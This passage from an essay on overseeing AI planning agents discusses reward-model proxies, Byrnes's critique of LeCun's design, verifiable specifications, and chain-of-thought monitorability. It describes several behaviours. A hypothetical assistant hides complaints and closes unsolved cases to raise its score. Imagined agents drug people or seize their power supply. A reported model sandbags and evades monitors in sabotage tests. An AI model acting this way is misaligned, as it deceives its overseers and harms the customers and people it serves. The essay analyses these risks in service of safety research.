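She could learn more by removing one step at a time and scoring the plan again, as with the changes to the three-move search tree. If the complaints form stays, new complaints return to 120 and the score falls to 0.85. If the silent cases stay open, the score drops to just over 0.60, below plan A's. So most of the plan's advantage comes from closing cases, and some comes from removing the form. This test shows her which steps raise the score, but not whether they should, which depends on what the reward model learned to reward.

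The scores in this example come from a simple formula, 1 − (open cases) / 2,000 − (new complaints) / 1,000. If the company had written the formula down, the overseer could see straight away that it has no term for problems solved. She could object to the omission, as a chess player could object to the penalty for an exposed king in a hand-written evaluation. A reward model with millions of parameters could give the same scores for every past week, but she would see only the totals.

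### Where the costs would come from

LeCun's design offers a partial answer. Its cost module contains a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost of future states. Meta AI gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as examples of intrinsic cost. With terms like these, people can check the critic's predictions against what later happens, much as they can check AlphaZero's value head against the result of the game. For example, if the critic predicts that a robot's battery will be flat by evening, people can check the battery then.

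The goal may still be less fixed than "hard-wired" suggests. In the paper's design, another module, the configurator, can adjust the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. An overseer would need a record of those adjustments as well as the plan.

The larger difficulty is specifying the part of the agent's objective that is supposed to make it considerate. LeCun suggests that the agent could find people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant, but a programmer can't write "a nearby person is in pain" as a simple formula over camera images. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows what code to write for this part.

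Byrnes tries to fill the gap by guessing what LeCun might have in mind. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans nearby are joyful, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and use it as part of the intrinsic cost. The frozen network would satisfy the requirement that the intrinsic cost never changes, but it would still be a learned value, and freezing it wouldn't reveal what it responds to.

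Byrnes then imagines what a capable planner might do with such a score. It could strap people into beds and keep them on a heroin drip, so that they constantly thank the robot and appear to be in no pain. Or it might discover that films with a certain strange texture produce an anomalously high score, and play them on a loop. The network's training would have included nothing like this. The critic poses a similar risk because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes argues that even simple drives could cause trouble, because an agent with a drive to avoid running out of power has a reason to prevent people from controlling its supply.

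These are thought experiments about a part of the design that LeCun described in a few sentences, and Byrnes concedes he may have misread it. He also accepts that some solution is possible in principle, because most humans have drives towards kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address the problems. I put more weight on Byrnes's point about search than on his heroin example, because it applies to much more ordinary agents.

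Suppose all the plans an agent considers are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring of 10 plans will then be overrated by 0.15 on average, the best of 1,000 by 0.32, and the best of a million by 0.49. An agent that compares more plans is therefore more likely to pick one because of a scoring mistake. This can also happen in chess, but there the mistake becomes clear by the end of the game.

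### Specifications and proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar concern about proxies, measures that stand in for what people want. A proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a strong planner optimises the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They also see serious difficulties in learning the objective from data. Even unlimited data from most sources would fit many reward functions, and the learned reward model is typically not interpretable.

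They prefer a specification that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. For the backlog, the company might require that each case stay open until the customer confirms the problem is solved or an employee signs off on it. Plan B would fail, and the overseer could see which requirement it broke.

This approach also makes it less important to read the plan. If the verifier produces a formal proof, a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people only have to understand that program, not the agent. They still have to trust the world model and the specification, so overseers spend their effort on the assumptions behind all the plans instead of on each plan.

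People can write down a standard for some tasks. A program translated into another language must do what the original did. A car must avoid collisions, even if nobody can define exactly what its object detector should report. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective of some kind, and their proposal at least makes it explicit.

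### Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as a possible model for training AI without writing down an objective. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search strengthens the policy before each round of training, a step Christiano calls amplification. Outside Go, the weak policy could be a question-answering system, and amplification could mean calling it many times to split a hard question into parts and answer each one. If the system starts out sufficiently aligned with what people want, and amplification preserves that alignment, repeated training might make it far more capable without a reward function.

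Christiano did not expect tree search to work as the strengthening step. He writes that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment". One reason, according to a commenter on the post, is that MCTS maximises whatever function people supply, and sufficiently strong optimisation of an imperfect function leads away from what they wanted. Another comment points out that someone eventually wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. That result keeps the training connected to reality, an advantage missing from a system that answers questions by consulting itself.

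In a reply on the website of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different objection. He agrees that people understand MCTS but rejects the general assumption that a system composed of aligned parts must itself be aligned. Each part might do its small calculation faithfully without understanding what the whole system uses it for. An overseer who approved every piece of a decomposed question could therefore miss the purpose of the answer. Even Christiano wanted to replace the search, so the comparison with AlphaGo Zero gives little support to the hope that readable search would carry over to open-ended agents.

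### Results that confirm the mistake

On Friday, the company's dashboard shows 60 open cases and 20 new complaints, as predicted for plan B. The managers are delighted and rate the week highly. Every figure the company records supports the assistant's score, but 690 customers are still waiting for help. If the company now trains the reward model on this week's rating, plan B will score even higher next time.

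KataGo's mistake about the ring could not persist in this way, because it made KataGo lose the game. The company needs a measurement that the reward model wasn't trained on. Phoning 20 of the 940 customers whose cases had left the queue would take little effort, but someone has to think of doing it. About 15 of the 20 would probably still have the same problem.

Other errors are too rare or too damaging to find by sampling. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may drive more aggressively once they get used to such cars. Even in unchanged conditions, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. With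 a chess engine, researchers can measure the failure rate over thousands of games, and a lost game does no damage.

### Written reasoning in language models

The closest current counterpart to a saved search tree is a language model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working on a problem. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text of a model's chain of thought may contain reasoning that matters. In a standard transformer, information passes from earlier layers to later ones for each token (a word or part of a word). A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, models don't have to write their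 reasoning down, but they often do. The text is useful in practice because models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

The record only partly causes the action, because the model's answer also depends on activations that the monitor doesn't read. No simple rule connects the text to the answer in the way that comparing visit counts connects AlphaZero's tree to its move. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden. Researchers can test the connection between text and answer by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

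Written reasoning is much easier to recognise than a hidden state, and unlike a search tree, it can include reasons. The assistant with the backlog might write that closing silent cases will improve the dashboard. The overseer would learn more from that sentence than from the score of 0.95. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate the text's legibility and its coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. High ratings would be encouraging, but a model could write a clear and complete argument and still have reached its answer in a different way.

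Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried mainly that this precedent would lead other companies to extend the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard.

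A chain of thought is a poor guide to the options the model left out. Sandmann and colleagues compare the training of reasoning models with Leela's. For each problem, the model samples several complete chains of thought, and training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely. Each chain is a single path through a tree of possible texts, with the model's probabilities acting as the prior. Sampled chains lack the values that Leela's search passes back up the tree, so nothing corrects a prior that is too low. If the model writes a successful chain once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing one, and without one, training has no successful chain to reinforce.

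Sandmann and colleagues offer this as an analogy and didn't test it on a language model. The analogy leaves out such models' ability to notice a mistake partway through a chain and try something else. But an overseer who reads the finished chain sees only the alternatives the model wrote about, without the visit counts and average values that a search tree would give for each.

Whether the goal is checkable depends on the task. A mathematics problem with a known answer has a result as clear as checkmate to train on. For advice or office work, developers may again have to rely on learned estimates of approval, and errors in those estimates may again fail to show up in the results. The chain of thought doesn't include the reward model's score, so the overseer can't test the score's effect by removing a step, as she could with plan B.

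A language model may also be able to control what it reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

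These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good news if the flags reflect what Astra did, but if they depend partly on its chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing fewer suspicious things there. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

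AlphaZero's training doesn't reward it for making its search tree look good. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways training could push written reasoning to look good. Developers might directly reward reasoning that is short or inoffensive, or they might reward answers that look good, which can affect the reasoning because the same parameters produce both. A planning agent could come under the same pressure if its developers trained it on an overseer's decisions to approve or reject its plans. It might learn to propose better plans, or to leave out details the overseer would object to, such as the complaints form in plan B.
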